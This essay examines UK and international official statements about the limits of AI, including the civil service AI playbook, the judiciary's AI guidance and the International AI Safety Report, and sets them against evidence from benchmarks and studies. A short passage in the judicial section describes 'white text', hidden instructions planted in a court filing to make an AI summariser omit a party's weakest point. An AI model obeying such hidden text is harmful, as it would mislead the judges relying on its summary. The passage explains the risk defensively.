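Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues describe similarly patchy evidence. The best systems at the end of 2024 averaged above 92% on undergraduate-level knowledge tests in subjects such as chemistry and law, but made simple common-sense errors and contradicted themselves. Some researchers take those errors as a sign that the systems lack a true understanding of how the world works. The interim report also warns that a model may give the right answer without having identified the causes behind it. For example, a model could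 correctly link umbrella sales to reports of flooding, but that link wouldn't help a minister reduce flooding.

British guidance mostly argues from how the models work. The generative AI article in the UK Government's *AI Insights*, a technical series that accompanies the playbook, explains that a model turns words into numbers and calculates which numbers are likely to come next. It concludes that the model doesn't understand the words beyond that. The description is roughly right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it alone. To predict what comes after "347 × 28 =" reliably, for any pair of numbers, a program has to do the multiplication in some form. So we can infer little about how a model arrives at its prediction from the fact that it predicts the next word. Similarly, a description of a brain as cells passing signals to each other leaves out everything the person knows.

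A defender of the guidance could answer with the serious philosophical position that people connect words to things they have seen and touched, while a language model has mostly connected them to other words.

### Which sentences a test could settle

A test could settle the claim about reasoning once GDS defined the word. If reasoning means solving problems, tests already exist and systems have passed them. If it means using logic rather than pattern matching, researchers can keep altering problems in ways that shouldn't matter and see whether the best systems still get them wrong.

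"Contextual awareness" can be tested too, but the result depends on the set-up. A chatbot that has no information about a department's staffing may have a great deal once someone connects it to the department's files. Telling officials that AI lacks contextual awareness could do some harm, because they might not think to check what data a tool can access. The *AI Insights* article on generative AI warns that a tool built into office software may be able to access any data its user can.

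The claim about understanding can be tested if it means practical understanding, but the word "actual" suggests something deeper, and no test score would be evidence against that. The claim about consciousness and sentience has the same problem. There is no agreed test for either in a machine, and a chatbot's own statements are weak evidence because it learned to talk from people who are conscious. The playbook may be right on both points, but it has no grounds for stating them without a hedge. Neither claim helps anyone decide whether to trust a chatbot's summary.

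### Guidance that contradicts itself

Elsewhere, the playbook says that AI systems can understand. It describes AI agents, systems that act on their own to reach a goal, as "capable of understanding their environment", and most of these agents run on language models. Its passage on natural language processing, a field in which it includes LLMs, describes software that uses word order and surrounding words "to understand the overall meaning of the text". A few pages later, the playbook says that LLMs have no actual understanding of content.

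Engineers often use "understand" loosely, as when they say a printer understands a file format, and that is probably what happened here. But readers cannot tell the loose uses from the strict ones.

The companion articles also contradict the playbook's claim that AI systems currently lack reasoning. In April 2025, ten weeks after the launch, the government added an article on agents to the *AI Insights* series. It describes language models as "providing reasoning and discovery abilities" to agents, and the sentence was still there after an update on 18 December 2025. The article on generative AI, which denies that AI has understanding, was updated the same day.

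In January 2025, before the playbook came out, the UK Government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* predicted that systems that "reason, plan and act" would arrive very soon. The playbook's foreword praises this plan. Both documents can be right if AI lacked reasoning in February and was about to acquire it, but then the playbook should have warned readers that one of the main limitations it listed might not last the year.

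Other official bodies have used the word "reasoning" differently. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator and a contributor to the playbook, writes that language models can let agents work with contextual information and "potentially" perform "iterative 'reasoning'". The adverb and the quotation marks around "reasoning" both signal doubt. The Australian Government's *Agentic AI addendum* takes the opposite position to the playbook and says without qualification that agents work through a cycle of "structured perception, reasoning, and action", although Australian officials may only have wanted a label for a stage in a software process.

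### The case for the playbook

The playbook says AI systems "currently" lack reasoning, and GDS dated it February 2025, so it would be unfair to fault the sentence for failing to predict the systems of 2026. But evidence against the sentence already existed when GDS published it, and the word "currently" doesn't answer that objection.

"Lack" can also mean "have too little of", as in a speech that lacks humour. In that sense, the sentence means that AI doesn't reason well enough, which is close to the consensus in the interim report and quite defensible for the tools on most office computers at the time. It would have been clearer if GDS had written that, because many readers will take "lack reasoning" to mean that AI doesn't reason at all.

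The best argument for a blunt warning that errs on the side of caution is that most civil servants have no time to study the difference between competence and performance, and too much trust in a chatbot can do more harm than too little. Under-reliance may waste an afternoon, while over-reliance may cause someone to lose a benefit payment or get the wrong advice about a visa.

The playbook could drop its claim about reasoning without losing any of the safeguards in the principle. Right after that claim, it says that AI systems are not guaranteed to be accurate and that users should have a process for testing their outputs. This guidance is equally simple and will still be true of much better systems.

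The claim could weaken the warning. A civil servant who watches a tool work carefully through a tax problem will see that the claim is wrong, at least as she understands it, and may doubt the advice next to it. GDS could have avoided this by writing something like "AI tools can make mistakes in reasoning, even when they sound convincing, so check any argument you rely on." The 2024 framework had already said much the same.

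### Whether anyone has revised it

At the launch, GDS promised to update the playbook regularly. In the foreword, Feryal Clark, the minister for AI and digital government, wrote that the government would "continuously revise and improve" it. On 29 August 2026, more than eighteen months after publication, the UK Government's page for the playbook listed no updates. The playbook had replaced the earlier framework, described in its own text as incomplete, after less than thirteen months.

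Officials still had the playbook in mind five months after the olympiad results. In December 2025, the Government Digital Service added it to an internal government hub for AI guidance, according to the agency's *Prime Minister's AI Exemplars*. The government updated the *AI Insights* articles the same month, so it would have been a natural time to reread the playbook's first principle.

The framework's page carries a notice that the playbook has superseded it, so nobody should mistake it for current advice. But the playbook's update log lists only new sections and reorganised chapters, not changes in what the guidance claims AI can do. To discover that the playbook had added reasoning to the list of things AI lacks, a reader would have to compare the two texts line by line, as in the table above.

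The Government Digital Service's *Guidance for AI adoption* sets out one planned change to the playbook, a revision of the section on buying AI, due in April 2026. It mentions no plan to revise the section on what AI can and cannot do.

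## Guidance for judges in England and Wales: one sentence kept through three editions

The judiciary of England and Wales has kept its AI guidance more up to date than the civil service has kept the playbook. It has revised the guidance twice in under two years, but both times it left one sentence unchanged: "the current public AI chatbots do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning."

The UK Judiciary issued the first edition on 12 December 2023, the second on 14 April 2025 and the third in October 2025. The sentence is the same in both copies of the third edition, though the one on the judiciary's website is dated 8 October and the one in *Judiciary issues new guidance on the use of artificial intelligence*, from EIN, an information service for immigration lawyers, is dated 31 October.

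| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal analysis | Not "convincing" | Same | Same |
| Legal research | "A poor way" to find what you cannot verify | Same | Same, plus advice to check final material against authoritative sources |
| Chatbots named as examples | ChatGPT, Google Bard, Bing Chat | ChatGPT, Google Bard, Meta AI | ChatGPT, Google Gemini, Meta AI |
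| New terms | None (first edition) | AI agent, prompt, hallucination and others | White text |
| Approved tool | None | Microsoft's Copilot Chat | Section removed |
| Chatbots' "view" of the law | Often based heavily on US law | Same | US "and historic" law |
| Chatbots' memory | They "remember every question" | Same, plus deletion after 30 days if history is off | Same |
| Signs of AI-written text | Five | Same five | A sixth, leftover prompts |

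White text is text that a computer can read but a person can't see, such as white letters on a white page. A litigant could use it to hide an instruction telling any AI tool that summarises the document to leave out the weakest point.

The Copilot section made the sentence about analysis harder to apply. The sentence is only about public chatbots, and Copilot Chat was a private tool on judges' own devices. But the April edition also said that all of its guidance applied to Copilot Chat. A judge who wanted Copilot to analyse a legal argument could have concluded either that the sentence applied or that it didn't.

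The editors clearly reviewed the text closely in October 2025, since they replaced the name Bard, which Google had dropped 20 months earlier, and added a clause to the entry on legal research, directly above the one on legal analysis. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), which announced that edition, mentions changes on bias, hallucination and confidentiality. It gives no reason for keeping the claim about analysis, and none of the three editions cites a test of that claim.

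The same sentence made a different claim in each edition, because "current" referred to different chatbots, so each reissue needed its own evidence. In December 2023 the word meant chatbots running models such as GPT-4, and in October 2025 it meant those running GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The guidance had no newer edition by 9 October 2026. On that date the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary published its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which guides senior judges and officials on adopting AI and gives October 2025 as the guidance's latest update. The statement calls AI's implications for justice "potentially transformative".

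### Tests of legal analysis

The best evidence against the sentence comes from American contract law. In Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, sixteen professors from fourteen US law schools wrote questions of the kind first-year students ask in office hours. The researchers chose 40, including questions about what a case or rule says, questions about policy, and hypotheticals, which require applying the law to a short set of facts. Each professor then wrote short answers to some of the questions, and so did two AI systems. One was Gemini 2.5 Pro, from the family behind one of the three chatbots the October edition names. The other was NotebookLM, a Google tool that had access to the professors' casebook.

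The professors then compared 2,918 pairs of answers without knowing who or what had written them, and picked the one in each pair they would rather give a student. Against the professors' answers, Gemini won 76% of the time and NotebookLM 75%. On hypotheticals, the questions closest to a judge's work, the figures were 74% and 73%. All sixteen professors preferred the AI answers overall, and the least enthusiastic chose them 56% of the time.

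The professors also flagged 3.5% of the AI answers and 12% of their colleagues' answers as likely to mislead a student or hinder learning.

Part of the gap comes from weak answers by some of the professors, whose individual win rates against the AI ranged from 3% to 51%. When Salinas and colleagues ranked everyone using all the comparisons, Gemini came first, one professor second and NotebookLM third. This suggests the AI was about as good as the best professor in the group.

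The AI probably won partly on content, not just style. Longer answers tended to win, but the AI won more often than the researchers predicted from length, structure, tone and similar features.

Later models seem to do at least as well. The researchers couldn't ask the professors for thousands more comparisons, so they used another AI model as the judge, after checking that it agreed with the professors' majority about as well as the most typical professor. The AI judge ranked every AI system above the professors on average, with Claude Opus 4.7 at the top. This is weaker evidence, because AI judges tend to favour long answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked below the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, so progress wasn't steady.

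The professors did their judging in August 2025, two months before the judiciary reissued its sentence. The paper is dated May 2026, so the October 2025 editors couldn't have read it, though anyone preparing the position statement in October 2026 could have.

Two limits of the study matter a lot for an English judge. It tested short answers for students, which are much easier than a dispute with hundreds of pages of contested evidence. It also covered American law, where chatbots should be strongest according to the guidance.

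Results from other legal systems are mixed. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) gave language models the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears disputes over public contracts. No model wrote a judgment that was consistent, logically sound and grounded in the right provisions, even with prompts designed for legal work. All of them scored zero for their use of legal provisions, yet the examiners rated their style and language exceptionally highly. *LexRubric* (2026), which tested models on open-ended tasks in Chinese law, found that the strongest general-purpose models could already handle many of the tasks but clearly needed to improve. Most strong models did better on exam questions than on advising clients, where they had to work out what the client wanted and organise the facts themselves.

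The sentence in the judges' guidance is therefore wrong as a general claim about legal analysis. Public models can write short analyses that experts find more convincing than those written by most of the experts' colleagues. The sentence may still have been right in late 2025 about drafting a full judgment, which the Polish exam tested. None of these studies covers English law.

### Legal research and invented citations

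Legal research means finding the statutes and cases that apply, and it comes before analysis. A chatbot can get the research wrong by relying on a case that doesn't exist and still argue very well from it.

The most important official claim about research is the High Court's statement, in its judgment of 6 June 2025 in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, that freely available AI tools "are not capable of conducting reliable legal research". The court's reasons were that their answers may be entirely wrong, cite sources that don't exist or attribute invented quotations to real ones. The judgment covered two cases in which lawyers had used AI, or were suspected of using it, to produce material that nobody checked. One was about a council's failure to house a man while it reviewed his case, and the other was a claim against a Qatari bank.

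The court's evidence was an appendix of false AI material from courts in several countries. That is good evidence that the tools invent cases, but it can't show how often, because correct citations don't lead to referrals to the High Court. The High Court also describes the tools loosely, as "trained on a large language model such as ChatGPT", but ChatGPT is a chatbot built on a model. A reader can't tell whether the claim covers a free chatbot that searches the web and links to each judgment.

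Still, this claim is much easier to defend than the one about analysis, because "reliable" sets a high standard. A tool can be useful without meeting it, and Charlotin's database shows that invented citations are still reaching courts. In *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, decided in 2026, the Upper Tribunal again dealt with fake authorities that lawyers had put before it.

An incident at another immigration hearing, reported by EIN, shows how little a warning can achieve. A barrister had relied on a Court of Appeal judgment that didn't exist. The panel gave him a copy of *Ayinde* and asked him to reconsider over lunch. After lunch he assured them that the case was real, based on "ChatGPT research".

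### Why a claim lasts longer in a judgment

A new edition of the judiciary's guidance replaces the old one, but a judgment keeps its date and wording, and lawyers go on citing it for as long as its legal points are useful. *Ayinde* is now in the law reports, and the entry from the ICLR, which publishes the official reports, lists it as guidance on lawyers' duties when they use AI for research (*R (Ayinde) v Haringey London Borough Council*, 2025).

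Precedent binds lower courts on points of law but not on what software can do, so a later judge could hear evidence and reach a different view. But someone would have to bring that evidence. A lawyer who has cited a fake case gains little by paying an expert to prove that chatbots usually find real ones, because the duty to check applies either way. The factual claim can therefore go unchallenged for years while courts keep quoting it for the sake of the duty stated after it.

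The Upper Tribunal has already copied the High Court's passage word for word into its 2026 decision. The law firm CMS, in its commentary *Taiwo v Homelets of Bath Ltd*, tells solicitors that *Ayinde* confirms that "generative AI is not a reliable legal research tool". The High Court limited its claim to freely available tools, but CMS's version also covers the products that legal publishers sell, which the court didn't discuss in that passage.

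Judges can add limits to claims about AI as well as drop them. According to Mondaq's *Upper Tribunal observes that uploading confidential documents into open source AI tools*, the tribunal accepted in the 2026 decision that legal AI programs are a step forward for focused research when properly trained professionals use them.

In *Ayinde*, the High Court also quoted the judiciary's sentence about analysis, from the April 2025 edition, as a warning that lawyers should heed. The quotation will stay in the law reports even if the judiciary deletes the sentence from its guidance.

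### Memory, American law and the signs of AI text

The guidance makes three other factual claims that can date.

The first is that public chatbots remember every question and can then use the information to answer other people's queries. The next paragraph of the UK Judiciary's October edition undermines this, because it explains that switching off the chat history should keep the data out of training and delete the conversation after 30 days. The real, narrower risk is that a company may train a later model on users' conversations, since models sometimes repeat pieces of their training text.

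UK Human Rights Blog's *The Latest Judicial Guidance on AI* (2025) repeated the claim, then added a correction after an AI expert sent in an answer from the chatbot Claude. According to that answer, the claim was wrong and the main chatbots don't train on conversations by default. The answer is poor evidence and is hard to reconcile with the guidance's advice to switch training off. The blogger saw no way to check it except by asking another chatbot, but the companies' published data terms would have been a better place to look.

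The guidance's claim about American law is more careful, hedged with "appear" and "often". The Chinese results suggest that a model can handle another country's law despite all the American material online, while the zeros in Poland suggest the opposite. Neither study measured how often American rules turn up in answers about English law. That would be easy to test with questions on which the two systems differ, such as who pays legal costs. The loser usually pays the winner's costs in England, while each side usually pays its own in the United States.

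The list of signs that a submission was written by AI will probably age worst. It includes unfamiliar cases, American spelling, and submissions that look persuasive but contain obvious errors. A user can ask for British spelling, and better tools invent fewer cases. The signs also pick out mostly bad AI text, so a judge who relies on them will miss the sound work and may conclude that AI analysis is worse than it is.

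### The Civil Justice Council's consultation

In February 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil justice in England and Wales, began a consultation on AI in court documents. Sir Colin Birss, the judiciary's lead judge for AI, chaired the working group. The council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026) described AI's capabilities as "changing rapidly" and warned that it might soon be difficult to tell when and how someone had used AI, which would make a list of telltale signs less useful.

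The council based its proposals on who is responsible for a document. For statements of case (each side's formal outline of its claim or defence) and skeleton arguments (written summaries of legal argument), it proposed no new rule if a named lawyer took responsibility. For trial witness statements, lawyers would have to declare that AI hadn't generated the content, including by rephrasing or strengthening what the witness said. Expert witnesses would have to explain how they had used AI and name the tools. In a survey of 525 experts, 20% had said they already used AI in their expert witness work.

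These proposals don't depend on how well AI reasons. A witness statement is meant to be in the witness's own words, and it isn't if a chatbot wrote it, however capable the chatbot is.

The final report came out in October 2026 with 15 recommendations, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. The working group asked the committee that writes the civil court rules for a new practice direction, a set of instructions that supplements those rules. It kept the declarations for witnesses and experts but rejected any general duty on lawyers to disclose their use of AI or name their tools. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026) reports that the group also wanted guidance for people without lawyers considered "as a matter of urgency".

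Researchers are advised always to name their tools, so it seems odd not to require the same of lawyers. The consultation paper's reason was that naming the tool might seem to shift responsibility from the lawyer to the software.

These are still recommendations, although judges can act sooner in their own cases. In November 2026, *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reported a judge's instruction to experts that matched the council's advice.

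### Whether to keep the sentence

Fake citations still reach the courts and cost people money. In *Taiwo*, the court ordered an applicant whose case had involved false citations to pay 75% of the other side's reasonable expenses from the point when a judge first refused permission. This is the usual argument for keeping the sentence, but it supports the guidance's entry on research, which would stay even if the sentence were removed.

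A better argument is that judges must decide cases themselves. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a case that researchers had earlier given to professional judges. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions. Sympathy for a party did not, though it did influence the judges. People can disagree about which way of judging is better, but a judge who delegated the analysis could end up delegating that choice too. This is a good reason for a rule against delegating decisions, and because it would be just as good if every chatbot argued flawlessly, the rule doesn't need a claim that they argue badly.

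The Polish exam is the best reason to keep some warning. The models that took it wrote well but got the law wrong, and a busy judge could miss such errors. But a judge who has read the judiciary's statement that chatbots are unconvincing may assume that a convincing answer is correct. The judiciary should instead warn judges that AI tools can produce persuasive legal analysis that is wrong.

Nearly every rule in the guidance would stay the same after the change. Judges would still have to check the accuracy of AI output before using it, read the underlying documents and take personal responsibility for what they sign. They would still have to keep confidential material out of public chatbots, since even a small chance of disclosure is too much in a sealed family case. They could still ask litigants what checks they had made.

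Only the advice against using chatbots for legal analysis would need rewriting, because the guidance gives no other reason for it. The guidance already allows generative AI as a "potentially useful secondary tool" in preparing judgments. A judge who has drafted her reasoning could reasonably ask a secure tool for the best argument against it, then look up every authority the tool cites.

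## The International AI Safety Report: a list of what AI cannot do, revised in public

The *International AI Safety Report* takes a different approach from the British guidance by publishing a short list of tasks that "most experts agree" AI cannot do and changing it in every edition. Three lists have come out since May 2024, enough to see how well the experts' agreement held up.

### Who writes it

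Governments commissioned the series at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it and has ultimate responsibility for the text. The UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Montreal, provide the staff. The 2026 edition has more than 30 writers, mostly from universities and research organisations.

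Governments nominate people to an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but they don't write or approve the report. For the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated one member. The United States had a member on the panel for the January 2025 edition but is not listed for the 2026 edition.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that outside specialists read early drafts, and that the panel, senior researchers, and representatives of companies and civil society then read a combined draft. The writers take up comments "where appropriate", so no reviewer has a veto. The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which all have a commercial interest in what the report says about their products. An asterisk in the reference lists marks research that comes wholly or largely from AI companies, so a sceptical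 reader can discount it.

### Three lists

All three lists are about general-purpose AI. The October 2025 update, an extra publication between editions, had no such list.

| Task that AI cannot do | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful robotics | "Household tasks" | "Household work" | "Household work" |
| Avoiding false statements | "Reliably" | "Consistently" | "With very high reliability" |
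| New ideas | "Entirely novel complex ideas" | Not listed | Maths and science problems that need "novel insight or heavy compositional reasoning" |
| Long projects | Not listed | Independent "multi-day programming or research projects" | Independent multi-day projects |
| Other languages | Not listed | Not listed | Performing as well in languages with much less digital presence than English |

The item on false statements has become easier to defend. Someone might call a chatbot reliable if 95% of its statements are true, but few people would say it has very high reliability, so the experts could keep the item on the list while chatbots improved.

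The item on new ideas was missing from the January 2025 list and returned in a narrower form a year later. Neither list includes a reason for the change. A reader comparing the first two lists could have concluded that AI had started to produce entirely novel ideas during 2024, that the experts no longer agreed on whether it could, or that they had dropped the item to make room for something else.

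That item also claimed more than the evidence behind it supported. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, the interim report of May 2024, said in its main text only that models' ability to form entirely new concepts "appears to be limited", and cited a single source. Its list dropped the hedge and included this among the things AI is "currently not capable of", so the overstatement was in the report before any journalist or civil servant summarised it.

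The interim report also explains that such lists are hard to write because users have often found ways to get better results from a model after its release, such as telling it to "think step-by-step".

### What happened between writing and publication

The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report was finished on 5 December 2024 and came out 55 days later. In between, OpenAI shared early test results for its o3 model, which beat every earlier model on several of the field's hardest tests of programming, science and abstract reasoning.

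The biggest surprise was on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. Bengio and many other experts had thought this test was out of reach. Bengio's signed note about it is near the front of the report, with a chart comparing o3 with its predecessors.

Bengio wrote in the note that o3 outperformed many, but not all, human experts on some tests, and that nobody outside OpenAI yet knew how it handled open-ended work. He told readers to keep in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the risk assessments were written. The editors left the main text unchanged and marked the affected passages with a dagger pointing to the note, so readers could see what the experts had thought in early December and what had changed since.

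None of the three items on the January list was about abstract puzzles, so o3 didn't refute any of them. If the list had included "solving ARC-AGI puzzles" in early December, most experts might well have agreed, but it would have been wrong by the time it was published.

### Updates between editions

By autumn 2025 the experts had decided that a yearly report was too slow. *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a shorter report published on 15 October, covers new capabilities and what they meant for a few risks. Bengio explains in the foreword that significant changes can happen within months, and sometimes weeks.

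Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, gave another reason: people quickly get used to progress. In January, models that write out intermediate steps were new, and their implications were uncertain. By October, millions of people used them every day and hardly noticed. Over the same period, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from about 5% to about 25%. Someone who last looked closely in January could have been badly wrong by October about what AI could do, even if they had forgotten nothing.

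The October update reported success rates instead of listing what AI couldn't do. The best agents completed fewer than 40% of tasks in a customer service simulation, 30% of 175 tasks in a simulated software firm, and 12% of open-ended web tasks such as planning a trip. Because these results are tied to a date, they are more useful than a general claim such as "AI cannot do office work".

A second Key Update, on managing risks rather than on capabilities, followed on 25 November 2025, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) announced the second full edition on 3 February 2026. That edition drew on evidence published before December 2025. The Australian Department of Industry's *First key update* (2025), a web page revised on 1 June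 2026, still counted only two updates.

A result can still lose its details when reports are published more often. The October update gave the size of METR's trial of coding tools and mentioned that the programmers knew their projects well. The February edition left out both details and gave no date for the tools. It stated only that AI "slowed down experienced programmers by 19% on complex coding tasks".

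### The UN panel's first report

The next broad assessment came from a different body, which the UN General Assembly set up in 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, not for their governments or employers, according to the United Nations (2026). Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair the panel. The members affirm a "broad consensus", but none has to endorse every point.

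The panel writes that "limitations remain" in reliability, performance across languages and cultures, dealing with physical systems, complex or multi-step projects, and producing factual output. It doesn't list things AI cannot do. This wording is safer, since a system can have limitations at a task and still do it quite often, but it is also less informative. A manager who reads that AI has limitations in multi-step projects doesn't learn whether to expect one failure in twenty attempts or nineteen.

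The panel's test scores are more informative. On FrontierMath, the expert mathematics benchmark, the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. On Humanity's Last Exam, it rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months.

Bengio, Clare and Prunkl put the best FrontierMath score at about 10% at the start of 2025, while the UN panel puts it at 19% for the same month. Neither gives the computing limit with its figure. The tests by McFadyen and colleagues suggest that a different limit could easily explain this gap, but the rise to 88% is far too large to be explained that way.

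The two bodies' reports are not independent, because some of the same people worked on both. Bengio leads both bodies, and Balaraman Ravindran of India sits on both panels. Two more members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the 2026 safety report. When both bodies say that robots are still poor at physical tasks, their agreement is less reassuring than it would be if they had no members in common.

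The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says on its *Preliminary Report* page that it will publish short briefs on fast-moving subjects, and another annual report in time for a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027.

### The lists against the AI of late 2026

The claim about novel insight no longer holds. In July 2026, *AISN #77*, an AI safety newsletter, reported a solution to a longstanding open problem in mathematics (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of a bigger result, VP ≠ VNP, which had been an open question since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the proofs on his blog that month.

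The problem is about two ways of turning a square grid of numbers into a single number, called the determinant and the permanent. Their formulas look almost the same. A computer can find the determinant quickly even for a big grid, but nobody had found a fast method for the permanent, and most experts suspected that none existed. The proofs show that no method using only additions and multiplications can find the permanent in a manageable number of steps as the grid grows. Both proofs have versions that a computer can check line by line. The models couldn't have copied the answer from their training text, because nobody knew it.

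The item was already doubtful when the experts published it in February 2026. They mention the gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in the same chapter, and examiners there choose problems that standard methods aren't enough to solve. The experts may have meant the kind of insight that research needs, but in that case they should have written "research problems".

The 2024 version of the item, about "entirely novel complex ideas", is too vague to score because it is unclear whether an idea that borrows a technique can count as entirely novel. Almost every proof uses earlier mathematics, including famous ones. If borrowing disqualifies an idea, hardly any human has had an entirely novel one. If it doesn't, the November proofs are a good counterexample.

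The claim that AI cannot do long projects is also no longer true without qualification. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude, supervised by one engineer, moved Bun, a software project of about 535,000 lines, from one programming language to another in 11 days. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) also describes AI agents as doing valuable work in software and science.

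A defender of the list could point to the word "independently", since an engineer was supervising. A rewrite is also easier than a new program in one respect, because the old version shows what the new one should do. And agents still succeed only some of the time on jobs that people hand over completely. In November, OpenAI estimated that its agents had finished, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they received in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. It would be fair to say that AI in late 2026 often fails at long projects without help, but not that it cannot execute them.

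How soon this item would become outdated depended on a figure that the list omits. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 edition reported that the best systems succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a person just over two hours. Their success rate reached 80% only when the tasks were as short as 25 minutes. The edition estimated that the length of task the systems could complete was doubling about every seven months, and the UN panel later estimated a doubling time of four to seven months.

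A two-day job, or 16 working hours, is three doublings from two hours, so at those rates AI would do it half the time after another 12 to 21 months. Reaching 80% success would take a little over five doublings from 25 minutes, or 21 to 37 months. The same trend gives two dates for when AI "can" do a two-day job, and they may be more than a year apart. An official deciding whether to give a job to an AI agent needs to know which success rate the experts had in mind.

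On the evidence up to July, the claim about household robots still holds. In February, Bengio and colleagues reported that the best robot models could follow the instruction "clean the kitchen" through a series of steps in an unfamiliar room, under controlled conditions. The models still did badly with oddly shaped objects and unexpected events. In July, the UN panel still counted physical systems among AI's limitations. One reason for the slow progress is that someone usually has to run a real robot to record how it moves, whereas language models learn from existing text.

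Benaich counts AI for physical machines among the main themes of 2026, so this item is worth rechecking before repeating it. Anyone who rechecks it would also need to decide what "useful" means, because a robot that takes ten minutes to fetch a cup is no use to most people but might be very useful to someone who can't get out of bed.

The claim about false statements also still holds. In October 2026 a non-profit called Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots practical questions about voting in the American midterm elections. NPR reported that 14% of the answers were wrong or out of date. That isn't very high reliability on any reasonable definition, although the error rate will be lower on easier subjects and higher on obscure ones. The item doesn't set a threshold for reliability. If chatbots got one answer in 500 wrong, experts would disagree about whether to take the item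 off the list, and both sides could defend their choice.

The newest item, on languages, is the best drafted because it includes its own standard of comparison. A tester can give a model the same questions in English and in Amharic and compare the scores. The February edition cites an evaluation across 83 languages that found much lower performance in those with few digital resources. It also cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday American culture and 12% of those about Ethiopian culture, though that tests knowledge more than language. The UN panel still reported uneven performance across languages in July, so this item also still holds.

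### Strengths and weaknesses of the method

The lists are better than the British guidance in several ways. Readers can see whose judgement they are getting. "Most experts agree" also implies that some don't, and the playbook's flat denial that AI can reason obscures that disagreement. Each list belongs to a dated edition, and the old editions are still available, so anyone can check them. Bengio published a correction within weeks of o3 appearing, whereas the judges' guidance was revised twice without any change to its sentence about chatbots' analysis.

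But nobody seems to have polled the experts, and none of the lists includes a count, so "most" could mean 55% or 99%. The International AI Safety Report could fix this quite easily by asking the more than 100 experts who already take part to vote on every item, then publishing the results. If 97% agreed about household robots and 60% about novel insight, readers would know to be more wary of the item on novel insight.

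Another problem with "most experts agree" is that it is a claim about experts, so an AI system that does the task doesn't strictly make it false. Most experts could agree and be wrong, as many were about ARC-AGI. Readers will still take it as a claim about AI, and the experts surely expect them to. An institution that borrows an item from the list should therefore check whether AI can now do the task, and not just whether the experts still agree.

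The report's slowness is a more serious problem. If the next edition comes out in February 2027, the evidence behind the current list will be at least 14 months old. At the rate Gringras and Salahshoor measured, the best models gain about 15 points on their index in that time, which is three-quarters of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Careful review makes some of the delay unavoidable, because a draft has to go to specialists, then to nominees from 29 countries, and then to companies and charities. The Key Updates show that the experts can work faster when they cover less.

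The review process probably also makes the wording vaguer. People with quite different views can all accept "useful" and "very high reliability" because each reader can apply a different standard. People would argue over a figure such as "99% of statements", but the argument would be worthwhile. A hospital and a travel agent need very different error rates, and neither can judge from "very high reliability" whether a system meets its needs.

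The lists also fit badly with the experts' own warning that it is difficult to prove AI cannot do something. A few pages before that warning, the 2026 edition has a table of five things that AI "cannot perform". The table has a picture for each item and will probably reach many more readers than the warning.

Bengio's note on o3 shows that the experts can correct the record openly, but they haven't done the same for the lists. They could add a line under each list explaining what changed since the last edition and why. For 2025 it might have read "We removed 'entirely novel complex ideas' because we could not agree on a test for it", if that was the reason.

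The writers could also build the lists from the results they already publish. The 2026 table's entry on long projects could have read, "In 2025, the best AI agents completed about half of software tasks that take a person two hours." That is a poor guide to the agents of December 2026, but it is still true, and readers can tell from the date that they should look for a newer figure.

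## British beef and BSE: how a hedged scientific opinion became "beef is safe"

Nobody yet knows how much harm mistaken official statements about AI will do. British beef is an older case whose outcome is known. From 1989 the government told the public that BSE, a new cattle disease, was most unlikely to harm people, and it was soon saying that beef was safe. On 20 March 1996 it announced that the disease had probably infected ten people, most of whom were already dead.

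Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease", destroys the brains of cattle. Government vets identified it in November 1986. The infectious agent seems to be a prion, a misfolded protein that makes normal copies of the same protein misfold, and ordinary cooking doesn't destroy it. Cattle caught it from feed that contained the ground-up remains of other cattle. The human form, variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD), is fatal and has mostly killed young adults. Symptoms can take ten years or more to appear, so in the 1980s nobody could tell from human cases whether beef was dangerous.

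Most of what follows comes from the BSE Inquiry, which the Labour government set up after it took office in 1997. Lord Phillips, a senior judge, chaired it, and the other members were June Bridgeman, a former civil servant, and Malcolm Ferguson-Smith, a Cambridge professor. They examined events up to 20 March 1996 and published their report in 16 volumes in October 2000.

### The Southwood report

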